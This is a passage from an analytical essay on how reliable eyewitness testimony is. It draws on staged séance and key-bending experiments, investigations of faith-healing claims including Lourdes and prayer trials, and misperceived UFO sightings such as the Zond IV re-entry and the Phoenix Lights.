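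This time the suggestion that an object was moving had no overall effect. Eleven percent of sitters reported that the bell moved, and 10 percent that the tambourine did. Movement of the bell was reported by 19 percent of believers, 12 percent of disbelievers and none of the uncertain. It isn't clear why the effect was so much weaker than in 1996, but the object, the performer and the questionnaire were all different. In 1996 sitters answered on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted anyone who circled 1, 2 or 3 as reporting movement, whereas in 1999 sitters ticked yes, no or uncertain.

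The suggestion that the slate was still may have worked very well. Eighty-six percent of sitters wrongly reported that it had not moved, compared with 9 percent for the candlestick. Wiseman and colleagues thought the candlestick's shape might have made it easier to see, which may explain some of the gap. Believers and disbelievers were wrong about the slate at similar rates, 86 and 88 percent, so disbelievers were no more inclined than believers to accept the suggestion, even though it suited their disbelief.

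Wiseman and colleagues compare these results with a 1980 experiment by Jones and Russell, who showed believers and disbelievers a staged demonstration of extrasensory perception that either succeeded or failed. Believers who saw it fail often remembered it as a success. Disbelievers tended to remember the demonstration correctly, even when it seemed to support extrasensory perception. The difference between the two groups was clearer than in either séance experiment.

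### A key that stopped bending

Wilson and French (2014), in *Magic and memory*, separated the effect of suggestion from that of other witnesses. They showed 180 students and college employees a two-minute video in which a magician posing as a psychic bent a key by sleight of hand and put it on a table. Half of the viewers heard him say that the key was still bending, which it was not. The researchers cut this remark from the soundtrack for the other half. Some viewers then discussed the video with a supposed fellow participant, secretly working for the researchers, who insisted either that the key had kept bending or that it had not.

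Among viewers who had no such discussion, 10 of the 30 who heard the magician's remark reported that the key went on bending, and none of the 30 who did not hear it did. This is better evidence for the power of suggestion than the comparison between the table and the bell, because everyone watched the same key. The planted witness had at least as large an effect. When that person insisted that the key had kept bending, 12 of the 30 viewers who had not heard the remark agreed, as did 18 of the 30 who had. When the planted witness denied it, 2 viewers who had not heard the remark and 7 who had still reported bending.

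Overall, 38 percent of believers and 17 percent of disbelievers reported that the key kept bending. The "believers" were the half of the sample with the higher scores on a questionnaire about the paranormal, and their average score was only about half the maximum. Two earlier experiments by Wiseman and Greening, using the same video, found no difference between believers and disbelievers. Wilson and French think their questionnaire measured belief better, but the difference between the groups could also vary by chance between samples.

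More confident witnesses were not more accurate. Among people whose partner had insisted that the key kept bending, those who agreed rated their confidence at 6.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.7 for those who correctly disagreed.

### What these reports are worth

A report's likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the false-report rate, because at most 100 percent of witnesses can report an event that happened. Even if every sitter would have reported a real levitation, a false-report rate of 31 percent limits the ratio to about 3.2, and a rate of 10 percent limits it to 10. Likewise, if 86 percent of people deny a movement that occurred, a denial counts against the movement by at most 1.2 to 1.

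| False report | Believers | Uncertain | Disbelievers | All | Highest possible ratio (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table moved (suggested) | 36% | 23% | 33% | 31% | 3.2 |
| Bell moved, 1996 (no suggestion) | 6% | 9% | 15% | 10% | 10 |
| Bell moved, 1999 (suggested) | 19% | 0% | 12% | 11% | 9 |
| Tambourine moved (no suggestion) | 5% | 14% | 12% | 10% | 10 |
| Slate stayed still (suggested) | 86% | 83% | 88% | 86% | 1.2 |
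| Candlestick stayed still (no suggestion) | 14% | 7% | 6% | 9% | 11 |
| Key kept bending (all conditions) | 38% | n/a | 17% | 27% | 3.7 |

For the table, the limit is 2.8 for a believer and 3.0 for a disbeliever, so it would be a mistake to discount the believer heavily and trust the disbeliever. For the key, the limits are 2.7 for a believer and 5.8 for a disbeliever, which supports a larger discount. When nobody suggested anything, believers made fewer false reports of movement than disbelievers, although only a few people in each group made any. A listener should therefore ask not only what the witness believes, but also what the medium said and whether the witnesses talked afterward.

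Belief had a much larger effect on how people interpreted the events. After the 1996 séances, 40 percent of believers thought they had witnessed something genuinely paranormal, compared with 3 percent of disbelievers. Thirty percent of believers and 8 percent of disbelievers reported other odd experiences, such as cold shivers or a sense of energy flowing around the circle. Among viewers who thought the key had kept bending, 13 of 33 believers considered the demonstration paranormal, compared with 1 of 16 disbelievers. These results fit the suggestion that bias increases when people have to interpret more.

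These limits apply to single reports. An average séance had 19 people, so at a false-report rate of 31 percent, about six would have said that the table moved. Someone who heard only from those six, and multiplied the ratios for their reports as if they were independent, could get a combined ratio of more than 1,000 in favor of something that never happened. But the reports were not independent, because all six people had heard the same actor, and the calculation would leave out the people who saw nothing.

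### How far the results apply

The sitters at the conventions had chosen to attend an event about strange phenomena, and 42 of the 152 people at the first set of séances never returned the second questionnaire. Depending on how those 42 would have answered, the true rate for the table could be anywhere from 22 to 50 percent. The evidence that answers varied with belief is also weak. Wiseman and colleagues report a p-value of .05 for both the table and the second bell, so a pattern at least this strong would turn up about one time in twenty if belief made no difference. Their test statistics correspond to p-values of 0.051 and 0.059, both just above the usual cutoff.

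A questionnaire that arrives two weeks later cannot show whether people saw the table rise, came to remember it rising, or were unsure and took the actor's word for it. The key experiment narrows this down a little, because the planted witness spoke after the video had ended and so must have influenced people's memory or their wish to agree. These experiments also reveal little about motivated reasoning. Few of the sitters had a strong reason to want the table to move, as someone hoping to hear from a dead child would. Wiseman and colleagues expect bereaved sitters like this to do worse, but they did not test any.

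The experimenters are witnesses too. Technical problems prevented any filming in 1999, so their report is the only evidence of what moved in that experiment. Wiseman, Jeffreys and colleagues (1999) had already described the first experiment in *The Psychology of the Seance*, an article for a skeptics' magazine, and the details differ from those in the later paper. The article dates the séances to 1997 and states that 34 percent of people had "actually seen the table levitate", although the questionnaire asked only whether it moved. It also describes feedback from participants after they received the results, whereas the later paper states that none of them got in touch. These slips don't affect the main finding, but they make the story slightly better, which is the kind of change Hodgson would have expected in a spiritualist's account. Wiseman and a believer have also run joint experiments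 on staring, which test more directly whether the experimenter's beliefs matter.

In *Eyewitness Testimony (Analysis)*, the philosopher Stephen Braude objects that such studies have little bearing on the best evidence for the paranormal. He argues that investigators watched the mediums D. D. Home and Eusapia Palladino repeatedly, at close range and in good light, and often knew what kinds of trickery to look for. In Palladino's case, they sometimes dictated notes to a stenographer on the spot. He adds that the errors in staged tests are much smaller than those needed to explain away the strongest cases.

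As Braude says, a false-report rate measured in a dark room does not apply to a bright one, but darkness does not explain all the errors. Miss Symons attended one of Davey's slate-writing sittings in full gaslight, and the people who misreported the key had watched a video and answered questions the same day. A small error can make a trick inexplicable, as when the officer forgot who put down the coin. None of these experiments tested trained observers who were looking for fraud in good light, so how often such observers make false reports remains unknown.

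Braude also points out that bias affects people who deny the paranormal, and gives the physicist Sir David Brewster as an example. Brewster attended a séance with Home in 1855 and afterward told a newspaper that everything he saw could have been done "by human hands and feet". In 1869, after Brewster's death, his daughter published an account he had written at the time. In it he described a table that "actually rose from the ground when no hand was upon it", and admitted that he could not explain it. Home may still have fooled him, but the private account is better evidence of what Brewster thought he saw than the public denial, which he made when his reputation was at stake.

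## Faith healing: testimonies, follow-ups and tests

A healing leaves something to examine afterward, unlike a table that seemed to rise in the dark. If a woman says that God cured her deafness on Sunday, an audiologist can test her hearing on Monday, and her old records may show how well she heard the week before. So investigators can check many healing testimonies even though nobody staged the events. Unlike the séance experiments, however, these checks do not give a false-report rate. A follow-up of people who testified shows how many of the testimonies were wrong, but it cannot show how likely an unhealed person is to testify, because it leaves out everyone who received prayer, stayed ill and kept quiet.

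### How a sincere testimony can arise without a cure

Patients and doctors often mean different things by a cure. The British Medical Association's *Divine Healing* (1956), evidence that a committee of doctors prepared for the archbishops of Canterbury and York, points out that patients look for freedom from symptoms, while doctors look for normal structure and function. The committee described a leukemia patient whom a spiritual healer had supposedly cured. The patient's spleen was still enlarged, which meant the disease was still there. A patient like this who says "I feel well" may be telling the truth, and friends may then report a cure.

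Many illnesses also fluctuate. People with arthritis are most likely to go to a healing service when their pain is at its worst, and it usually then eases whether or not anyone prays. The American surgeon William Nolen, who investigated healers in the 1970s, thought that half of all illnesses end by themselves and another fifth respond to suggestion, according to *The Faces of Miracles*, an online account of his work. By this rough estimate, a healer who did nothing could expect about 70 percent of patients to improve.

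Pain can fade temporarily in an excited crowd. The British doctors compared this to the effect of morphine, which dulls pain without treating its cause. They also found that people who credited a healer had often continued their prescribed treatment, which emerged only when someone asked. Sometimes the original diagnosis was wrong. More often, the committee thought, the diagnosis was right but a disease that a doctor expected to be permanent or fatal took an unusual course. Cancers occasionally shrink without treatment, for example, and a clergyman who happened to visit beforehand may get the credit.

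Failures are much less likely to become public. Nolen heard of a Canadian businessman who went to the Philippines to see a "psychic surgeon", a healer who pretends to remove diseased tissue with bare hands. The businessman grabbed his supposed kidney stone before anyone could destroy it, and a pathologist found it was a lump of sugar. He was too ashamed to press charges. Another patient came home delighted with an operation on his bowel and sent the healer an extra donation. Months later his intestine perforated and he needed emergency surgery. His testimony in the first few weeks would have been sincere and enthusiastic.

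A healer with many patients can collect enough testimonies to fill a book even if very few of them improve. Harry Edwards, the best-known British spiritual healer of the mid-twentieth century, received about 10,000 requests a week for healing at a distance. If only 1 percent of those people improved for unrelated reasons and wrote to thank him, he would have received 100 such letters a week. In 1953 he published extracts from thousands of letters. *Harry Edwards*, a sympathetic article in the Psi Encyclopedia, reports that a firm of accountants certified that the letters existed and seemed genuine. That ruled out one kind of fraud, but the accountants could not tell whether anyone had recovered, or why.

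People with no religion can make all of these mistakes too, for example when their back pain fades after a course of herbal pills. A religious commitment adds a ready explanation for the improvement and an audience that wants to hear about it.

### Healings declared before they appear

Some testimonies express faith rather than report an observation. Many Pentecostals, members of a Christian movement that stresses miraculous gifts of the Holy Spirit, believe that Christ's death brought healing from sickness as well as forgiveness of sin. Some of their churches conclude that healing already belongs to believers, who should claim it by faith and say so aloud before their symptoms change. Preachers often cite Mark 11:24, where Jesus tells his followers to believe that they have received what they pray for. A woman who follows this teaching may say "I am healed" while she is still in pain, to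 express her trust in God. She may think that saying "I am still sick" would show a lack of trust.

For *All Things Are Possible* (2011), the sociologist Jörg Stolz analyzed a video of a 2003 healing workshop in a Swiss gymnasium, led by the preacher Ian Andrews, and interviewed people who attended such meetings. They told him that some people claim a healing because they think claiming it makes it more likely. They also said that a healing may have happened but not yet "manifested", or that a person may lose it by not holding on to it through faith. With explanations like these, a continuing illness does not count against the claim.

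When people declare themselves healed as an act of faith, the value of testimony as evidence can fall greatly. Suppose nine in ten people who recover will testify, and one in a hundred people who do not recover will testify by mistake. The likelihood ratio is 90. If another tenth of the unhealed declare themselves healed as an act of faith, the ratio falls to about 8, although this added group has neither misperceived anything nor tried to deceive anyone. In a church where everyone makes the declaration whatever happens, the ratio is 1. Fellow members may understand what the speaker means, but an outsider who takes the words as a medical report will not. A listener can often find out whether the speaker is reporting a recovery by asking what they can do now that they could not do yesterday.

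People who make such declarations can be sincere. The pastor of Faith Assembly, an Indiana church, taught that God would directly heal all a believer's ills. Christianity Today, an evangelical magazine, reported that more than 50 of the church's members had died after rejecting medical treatment. Some of the dead were babies. Risking a life on a belief is strong evidence that someone holds it, but it is not evidence that the belief is true.

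At the workshop Stolz studied, Andrews announced 17 healings that the Holy Spirit was supposedly performing in the hall. Pentecostals call such announcements "words of knowledge". Ten were specific enough to confirm, and people came forward to claim six of those. The matches were often loose. Andrews announced that a woman's breast lump had completely gone, but the woman who claimed this healing said her tumor was still there and felt softer. Because about 300 people were present and he listed many common complaints, he could expect someone to respond to most announcements. Andrews believed that more than 95 percent of his words of knowledge proved correct.

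Of the twenty-four people who testified, Stolz counted nine who said they were healed, five who said they were partly healed, six who did not seem to be healed, and four who described only an emotional experience. Helpers had already screened the people who wanted to speak, and Andrews had repeatedly asked to hear only from the healed. When a deaf woman reached him and said she still could not hear well, he sent her back to her seat. Stolz once saw a speaker at another meeting check each healing on the spot. The checks exposed so many failures that the mood became embarrassed, and the leaders of the congregation took over.

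One man Stolz interviewed had testified that the ringing in his ears stopped after a prayer. He had accurately reported his experience at the time, but later realized that the ringing had not stopped and explained that the hall had been too noisy for him to tell.

Stolz did not find these believers especially gullible. Many suspected that some speakers manipulate their audiences and that some people testify because they want to be on stage. They still trusted that God heals, partly because most of them knew someone whose recovery had impressed them.

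### Checking the claims against records

Louis Rose, a psychiatrist at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, spent several years trying to find out what had happened to people whom healers said they had cured. He watched Edwards at work in 1951 and conceded that dozens of people with arthritis seemed to improve, at least for a time. He also saw one woman leave the platform apparently cured and later noticed her using her sticks again. Edwards then supplied nearly a hundred cases. Rose collected others from healers, patients and the press, and asked doctors for the records. He published his results for 95 cases in the British Medical Journal in 1954.

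| What Rose concluded | Cases |
|---|---|
| He could not get medical or other records | 58 |
| The records differed so much from the claim that he went no further | 22 |
| The patient improved while also receiving medical treatment | 4 |
| The patient functioned better, but the disease had not changed | 4 |
| The patient improved and then relapsed | 3 |
| The healer may have helped to improve a physical disease | 2 |
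| A physical disability eased or disappeared after the healer's treatment | 1 |
| The patient kept getting worse | 1 |

Rose learned nothing either way about 58 of his 95 cases, so it would be misleading to say that he found one cure in 95. In 22 of the 37 cases with usable records, or about three in five, the records contradicted the claim. That is a high rate of error, but Rose explained in detail what was wrong in only two of the 22. Psi Encyclopedia reasonably complains about this, and that he did not say which healer had supplied which case. Readers have to take Rose's word for most of the contradictions, and he doubted from the start that such cures occurred.

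Edwards replied that the records were bound to disagree with the results because doctors changed their diagnoses once a patient had recovered. This may have happened sometimes, but he could use the same argument to dismiss any record that went against him. A diagnosis recorded before the healing cannot have been changed to fit the outcome, so the dates on the records matter a great deal.

In one of the two cases where Rose thought a healer might have helped, a man had been blind in one eye for 50 years because of a cataract, a clouding of the lens. He asked Edwards for healing at a distance and found that he could see. His optician apparently called it miraculous. An eye specialist told Rose that the clouded lens had slipped out of the way. Surgeons used to move the lens deliberately in an operation called couching. The man was therefore right that he had regained sight in that eye, and only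 the cause was in dispute.

The other was a man with throat cancer. After Edwards treated him, two specialists examined him under anesthetic and found no cancer. One suggested that the earlier biopsy had happened to remove all of it, which Edwards called a "fantastic evasion". This is possible, because a biopsy can remove the whole of a very small tumor, but the specialist offered the explanation only after the cancer had gone, and doctors also have beliefs to protect. The Spectator (1957) called for a "much more serious investigation" of healing than the British Medical Association had carried out.

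### After a Kuhlman service

Nolen's best-known investigation was of Kathryn Kuhlman, an American evangelist who drew thousands to her services and appeared weekly on television. He volunteered as an usher in the wheelchair section. When Kuhlman announced that someone was being healed of bursitis, Nolen, who had bursitis in his elbow, wondered for a moment whether he was the one. The suggestion affected him even though he did not share her beliefs and had come to observe.

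He then saw a young woman limp to the front on a leg withered by polio, waving her brace, while the crowd applauded her cure. Her leg looked just as it had ten minutes earlier. Kuhlman's assistants turned back people with obvious physical defects, such as broken bones.

With Kuhlman's permission, Nolen collected names and interviewed 23 people who had said they were healed. About two months after the service some still felt better, but he found no cure that doctors could not easily explain. A woman who had announced that her lung cancer was gone actually had Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and it had not changed. A young man with liver cancer died twelve days after the service. Another cancer patient, who had taken off her back brace and jogged across the stage, woke in severe pain at four the next morning and spent the following week in traction.

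Nolen's critics objected that he went to only one service and did not trace everyone who had claimed a healing there. If the 23 cases he traced were typical, they rule out a high success rate, because he would very probably have found at least one real cure if more than about one claim in eight had been real. But 23 cases are far too few to rule out one cure in every hundred or every thousand claims. The physician Richard Casdorph soon published a book of other cases that he thought were miraculous, with medical evidence for them.

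Nolen was not a neutral observer either, since the scene with the brace had revolted him. This hardly matters for findings such as the death of a man with liver cancer, which his opinion of Kuhlman could not affect. It matters more where he judged that an improvement was the kind a doctor would expect. Nolen thought Kuhlman sincerely but mistakenly believed that her services cured physical diseases. She saw people on stage, at their best moment, and their families and doctors learned the bad news later.

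### Tests of hearing and sight in Mozambique

A researcher who measures people before and after prayer does not have to rely on what they say about the change. Candy Gunther Brown, a professor of religious studies at Indiana University, led a study of this kind at Pentecostal healing meetings. *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Proximal Intercessory Prayer (STEPP)* (Brown, Mory and colleagues, 2010) examined "proximal" prayer, in which the person praying is close by and often touches the patient.

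Brown and colleagues tested 24 people in rural Mozambique, 19 of them male, who said they had trouble hearing or seeing. Fourteen had impaired hearing and eleven had impaired sight, so one person had both. The team enrolled people one after another instead of choosing the most impressive cases. They tested hearing with an audiometer, which plays tones of different loudness, and sight with eye charts that don't require literacy. They repeated the tests after the prayers.

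On average, both hearing and sight improved, with a p-value below .003 for hearing. Two people could hear tones at least 50 decibels quieter than before, roughly the difference between ordinary conversation and a faint rustle. Three went from 20/400 vision or worse to 20/80 or better. A woman named Maryam could not at first make out a hand with two raised fingers a foot away. A healer put a hand on her eyes, hugged her and prayed for less than a minute. She could then count five fingers and read the 20/125 line of the chart, according to a report reproduced by Piippo (2010), a religious blogger.

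These results are much better evidence than a testimony from the stage, but they do not show that prayer caused the gains. The study had no control group of people who took the same tests twice with a conversation or a rest in between. Both the patients and the testers knew that the prayer had taken place, and researchers who know which result to expect can influence what they measure. Hearing test results also depend on how the patient responds. A nervous person may wait until a tone is unmistakable before responding, then respond to the faintest sound after some practice and encouragement. Someone hoping for help may also do less than their best on the first test. Background noise at an outdoor meeting can change between tests. The statistical test shows that the improvement was probably not due to chance, but it does not rule out these explanations, because each would produce a real, repeatable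 improvement in scores.

Brown and colleagues answered some of this in advance, arguing that the gains were larger than those in earlier studies of hypnosis and suggestion, and a second study in Brazil produced similar results. The comparison is of limited use because the earlier studies tested different patients under different conditions, and a second study without controls can repeat the first one's error. According to HealthDay's *Can Hands-On Prayer Help Heal?*, the team did not rule out a placebo effect as the cause of much of the improvement. Some believers would not find this a serious objection, since better sight is a benefit even if it comes from being hugged and encouraged. *Studying Divine Healing Practices* argues that the social interactions in healing rituals can sometimes produce measurable health benefits.

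The team also disclosed that its attempts to collect data in the United States had failed, and suggested that faith is weaker where people can get medical care. *Templeton prayer study meets expectations* (2010), a scathing blog post, presents the failure as proof that the effect vanishes under proper scrutiny, but failing to collect data doesn't show that there is no effect. Still, the team's explanation would protect the claim from any negative result in a rich country, just as Edwards's reply protected him from medical records. A fairer test would use the same Mozambican meetings, with everyone retested a week later by someone who did not know who had received prayer.

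A single patient with good clinical records can be more informative. Pneuma Review's *A Social Anthropologist’s Analysis of Contemporary Healing, Part 1* describes a deaf British girl, Rebecca, who saw her audiologist on 8 March 1983 for a new hearing aid. The next evening she ran downstairs and told her mother that she could hear. The consultant said this was impossible and asked for new tests. On 10 March her hearing tested as normal, and neither the consultant nor the audiologist could explain it. The clinicians who knew she was deaf were reluctant witnesses to her recovery, and her appointments were only two days apart.

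The main doubt is what was wrong with her. Some children with nothing physically wrong with their ears perform like deaf patients on hearing tests, and they can recover suddenly. Ruling this out would require an earlier test that did not depend on her responses, such as a recording of her brain's reaction to sound.

### The medical process at Lourdes

Pilgrims have reported cures at Lourdes, in southwestern France, since a girl there described visions of Mary in 1858. Doctors have run a medical bureau at the shrine since the 1880s. Anyone who claims a cure has to supply medical records from before it, and doctors may follow the case for years before an international committee decides whether medicine can explain the recovery. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Lourdes Cures*, the bishop of the person's home diocese, not the doctors, decides whether to call the cure a miracle.

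Mystics of the Church (2010), a devotional website, lists the strict criteria a case must meet: a serious illness, a sudden and complete cure, no convalescence, and no regular medication that might have caused the recovery. The doctors also assess the patient's personality, to guard against false claims and hysteria. Tests done after a recovery cannot prove that the patient was ill, so a case with poor early records usually fails.

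People have reported more than 7,000 cures at Lourdes, and by April 2025 the Church had recognized 72 of them as miraculous, about 1 percent. Many of the rest lacked records, as most of Rose's cases did, and others had a possible medical explanation, so they are not all known errors. The last two of the 72 were the cures of John Traynor, recognized in December 2024, and Antonietta Raco, recognized in April 2025. Raco, an Italian woman who had primary lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement, reported her recovery after a pilgrimage in 2009.

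Traynor was a British sailor whose wounds in the First World War left him with epilepsy and a paralyzed arm. He recovered at Lourdes in 1923, and the Catholic Church recognized his recovery as a miracle 101 years later. Doctors who traveled with his pilgrimage examined him before and after, and a modern member of the Lourdes committee found their reports in the archives. The Ministry of Pensions kept paying him a disability pension. Believers treat this as official proof that his injuries were incurable, but it could equally mean that the ministry did not reconsider his case.

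The Lourdes doctors are mostly sympathetic to the shrine, but they have reason to be careful, since a recognized miracle that later proved false would embarrass the Church. The British Medical Association's committee found no evidence that spiritual healing alone cured physical disease, but it acknowledged that the Lourdes bureau tried to exclude hysteria and approved very few cases despite "immense pressure of popular enthusiasm". The committee preferred to call the few remaining cures inexplicable for now rather than force an explanation on them.

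The number of recognitions also depends on how hard the Church looks. The Sanctuary of Our Lady of Lourdes' *Miraculous healings* lists nine consecutive entries, numbers 17 to 25, with dates in 1907 or 1908, and the fiftieth anniversary of the visions fell in 1908. The cures themselves were spread over many earlier years, so the cluster reflects when bishops were reviewing old cases.

François, Sternberg and Fee reviewed the medical history of Lourdes in a 2014 journal article. They studied 411 cures from 1909 to 1914 and closely examined 25 later ones that the Church had acknowledged. They found that early records were crude or missing and that the methods improved over time. They concluded that the Lourdes phenomenon "still awaits scientific explanation". A Christian blog reported this under the title *Medical Historians Agree Lourdes Cures are Unexplainable* (2013). The title presents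 three people's view as a general agreement, and it calls the cures unexplainable when the three had said only that they were still unexplained.

An unexplained recovery is strong evidence that the shrine heals only if such recoveries happen there more often than elsewhere. The astronomer Carl Sagan roughly calculated that if 100 million people had visited Lourdes, and 5 percent of them had cancer, between 50 and 500 should have recovered by spontaneous remission, which he put at one case in 10,000 to 100,000. The Church had recognized only three cures of cancer, so Sagan joked that the sick might do better to stay at home. The comparison is unfair, because most remissions would fail the shrine's requirements for suddenness and documentation, and many would never reach the bureau. But Sagan was right to look for a baseline, and nobody knows how many seriously ill people who never go to Lourdes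 have sudden, complete and well-documented recoveries.

### The STEP trial of prayer at a distance

Randomized trials can supply such a comparison. The largest trial of prayer was the Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer, or STEP, published in 2006 by the cardiologist Herbert Benson and colleagues. It is unrelated to the Mozambique study, which has a similar acronym. STEP enrolled 1,802 patients having heart bypass surgery at six American hospitals. Three Christian groups prayed for some of them for two weeks, starting around the time of the operation, using only each patient's first name and last initial.

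The researchers told two groups of patients that strangers might or might not pray for them. In the group that received prayers, 52 percent of patients had complications, compared with 51 percent in the group that did not. A third group knew that strangers were praying for them, and 59 percent of those patients had complications. Nobody has established why this group did worse. Some patients may have worried that they must be very ill to need the prayers, or the difference may have been due to chance.

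The first two groups did not know who was receiving prayer, so hope and suggestion could not make one do better than the other. This is the strength of *blinding*, which means keeping observers from knowing which result the hypothesis predicts in each case. The trial is good evidence that adding prayers by strangers did not reduce complications from this operation, but it reveals little about the testimonies from Mozambique or from Kuhlman's services. Healers there touched people, spoke to them and raised their hopes, and the claim was that a few people recover dramatically. Comparing complication rates among some 600 patients per group could easily miss a benefit to one person in a thousand. Most patients in every group probably also had relatives praying for them, so the trial tested the effect of additional prayer, without a group that received none.

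Believers have also objected that God has no obligation to take part in an experiment. That may be so, but anyone who dismisses an unsuccessful trial for this reason can't also cite a successful one as evidence for prayer.

### Keener's defense of the witnesses

The New Testament scholar Craig Keener has made the fullest case for taking healing testimonies seriously, in *Miracles* (2011) and *Miracles Today* (2021). Hume had set miracle reports against the uniform experience of humankind, and Keener replies that experience is not uniform. Drawing on a 2006 survey of Christians in ten countries, he estimates that some 200 million Pentecostals and charismatics in those countries alone would say they had seen or experienced divine healing, as would many other Christians. He accepts that a large number of these people are mistaken and that many who pray stay ill. But he argues that rejecting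 every report requires confidence that all of them are wrong, and that a critic who starts by assuming miracles never happen will not find out whether they are.

Keener also argues that many witnesses had no commitment to Christianity beforehand. In China, for example, large numbers of converts say they became Christians, sometimes despite serious social consequences, because they or a relative recovered after prayer. He thinks Western scholars dismiss witnesses in Africa and Asia too readily, although they would trust the same people about other things they had seen. One of his witnesses is his mother-in-law in the Republic of the Congo, who found her young daughter not breathing after the child cried out about a snake. She carried the girl to a family friend, an evangelist, who prayed for her, and the girl revived and recovered fully.

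His best cases include medical testimony. Barbara Cummiskey, of Illinois, had severe progressive multiple sclerosis, and by 1981 she was bedridden and needed help to breathe. That June, while friends were visiting, she heard a voice telling her to get up and walk, and she did. Two physicians who had treated her later wrote accounts of her recovery. Multiple sclerosis often eases for a time, but a remission would not normally let someone walk at once on legs that had wasted for years.

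Keener is right that a low opinion of believers, or of people in poor countries, doesn't justify dismissing their reports without checking them, but his large numbers are less persuasive. Millions of reports could outweigh a very low prior if their errors were independent, but remissions, uncertain diagnoses and unreported failures bias healing testimonies in the same direction everywhere. The survey counted people who believe they have witnessed a healing and did not examine any of the patients.

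Converts who report healings did not start out wanting to confirm Christianity, which removes one reason to discount what they say. But among non-Christians who ask for prayer in desperation, those who get better are the most likely to convert and tell the story, while those who get worse go back to their old lives or die. This would produce many converts with healing stories even if prayer had no effect on health.

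Cases like Cummiskey's are harder to dismiss, and Keener's argument depends mostly on them. An outside neurologist would need her complete records to assess her case, partly because doctors in 1981 had to diagnose multiple sclerosis without the MRI scans that later became routine. Her physicians' accounts are still much better evidence than any number of anonymous testimonies, because they had examined her when she was ill.

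### What makes a report of healing strong

Recoveries like these rarely appear in medical journals. The Blonde Theist, writing as a believer, acknowledges this in *Peer-Reviewed Miracles* and discusses a published exception, the case of a man who regained movement that his wasted muscles should not have allowed. Clarissa Romez and colleagues have since published two case reports that rely on medical records.

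Their first, published in 2019, describes a boy whose stomach did not empty properly and who had depended on feeding tubes for 16 years. In 2011 he received prayer at a Pentecostal church, felt something like an electric shock in his abdomen, and began to eat normally. Doctors removed the tubes four months later. The second, from 2021, describes a woman who lost her central vision at 18. In 1960 doctors recorded that she was legally blind and had damage at the center of both retinas. She and her husband said her sight came back at once when he prayed in 1972. An examination in 1974 measured her vision at 20/100, and from 2001 to 2017 her vision with glasses was between 20/30 and 20/40.

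Romez and colleagues were looking for cases that would support healing by prayer, and this affected which patients they wrote about. It could not have affected the woman's eye examination in 1960, because the doctor did not know that anyone would later claim a miracle. Her records therefore establish that she could see far better in 1974 than in 1960, whatever the beliefs of the people who reported it. We have only the couple's word that the change was instantaneous, because her last examination before the prayer was in 1971 and the next was in 1974. The 1960 diagnosis may also have been mistaken, although she would then have had some other condition that blinded her for twelve years and went away.

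The most useful record of a claimed healing begins with a disease that seldom improves by itself and an objective test for it, done shortly before the prayer by someone with no stake in the result. The test should be repeated soon afterward, ideally by an examiner who does not know about the prayer, and again a year or more later. The report should list every other treatment the patient received. A believer who supplies all this deserves more trust than a skeptic who attended the same service and saw nothing. Skeptics who declare a healing false should also have to show the records.

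*What Makes for Credible Religious Testimony?* (Farias Martelli, 2025) describes four studies in which students and other volunteers judged religious stories more credible when the stories gave them a physical reaction, resembled their own experiences or came from someone who seemed honest. Honesty is worth looking for, but it isn't enough to show that a healing happened. The man with the ringing ears was honest, and so was Kuhlman, as far as Nolen could tell.

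Even perfect records of one patient cannot show how many others received the same prayer and stayed ill. To find out, a church could write down the name and diagnosis of everyone who comes forward at a service before anyone prays, then ask a hospital to examine them all six months later. If several people with long-standing, well-documented blindness could then see, the result would be remarkable even if every witness had expected them to be healed.

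## UFO sightings that were later explained

Reports of strange lights in the sky usually can't be checked against anything like a medical record, but investigators can sometimes establish what the light was and compare the accounts with it, as in the staged séances. Nobody planned most of these sightings, and many of the witnesses were ordinary people who happened to be outdoors.

### The re-entry of Zond IV

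On the evening of 3 March 1968, people from Kentucky to Pennsylvania saw a procession of fiery objects with golden-orange tails cross the sky. They were watching pieces of Zond IV, a failed Soviet moon probe, burn up about a hundred miles overhead. The US Air Force received 78 reports. Hartmann found about 30 of them detailed enough to analyze in *Processes of Perception, Conception, and Reporting*, his chapter of the Condon Report (the University of Colorado's UFO study for the Air Force).

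| What witnesses reported | Reports (of about 30) | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| No sound | 20 | Yes |
| Objects in "formation" | 17 | Misleading |
| Less than 20 miles away | 13 | No |
| Straight, steady motion | 12 | Yes |
| Perhaps a meteor or a re-entry | 12 | Yes, or nearly |
| Shaped like a cigar, rocket or saucer | 7 | No |
| A curve or change of direction | 6 | No |
| Windows | 3 | No |
| Noise | 1 | No |

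One witness described a "fat cigar" with square windows lit from inside and a fuselage of flat sheets that looked riveted together. Another described a wingless jet with many windows, on fire at both ends.

Most witnesses got the simplest features right, but most reports were not good enough to identify the object. Hartmann judged that about a quarter of the reports pointed to a re-entry, another quarter were misleading, and the rest were too vague to help. He had found similar proportions the year before, when he saw a satellite fragment burn up over Tucson and 15 people telephoned him with their own accounts.

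The witnesses who made the worst mistakes also wrote the most. The two longest unsolicited reports both described a cigar-shaped craft with lighted windows, while people who recognized a re-entry wrote briefly, and some gave an account only when asked later. Hartmann called this the "excitedness effect". Because of it, the reports are not a fair sample of the people who saw the objects, and the three out of 30 that described windows do not give the rate of false reports among everyone who saw them.

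Hartmann estimated that 23 million people lived where the re-entry was visible. If only one in a million had reported windows, there would have been 23 descriptions of the same nonexistent craft from people who had never met. Their agreement would add little evidence that the craft existed, as with the séance sitters who said that the table moved.

### The Phoenix Lights

As many as ten thousand people saw lights over Arizona on 13 March 1997, when many were outdoors looking for the comet Hale-Bopp. At about eight o'clock a V of lights passed over the town of Prescott and flew south to Phoenix. Nine bright lights appeared in an arc southwest of the city at ten o'clock and went out one by one. The famous videos show this second event. After initial denials, the Air Force admitted that National Guard aircraft had dropped flares over a military range at that time.

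The earlier lights gave rise to the stories of a gigantic craft. In *Calibrating the Instrument*, Bullard, a folklorist who thinks some UFOs may be a real unknown phenomenon, collected 128 published accounts of that night. Of the witnesses, 87 percent described a triangular pattern and 79 percent said it headed south. Of those who counted the lights, 68 percent saw five. But 37 percent reported a solid craft carrying the lights, while 54 percent reported only lights. No witness reported both a craft and a separate formation, which suggests everyone was looking at the same thing.

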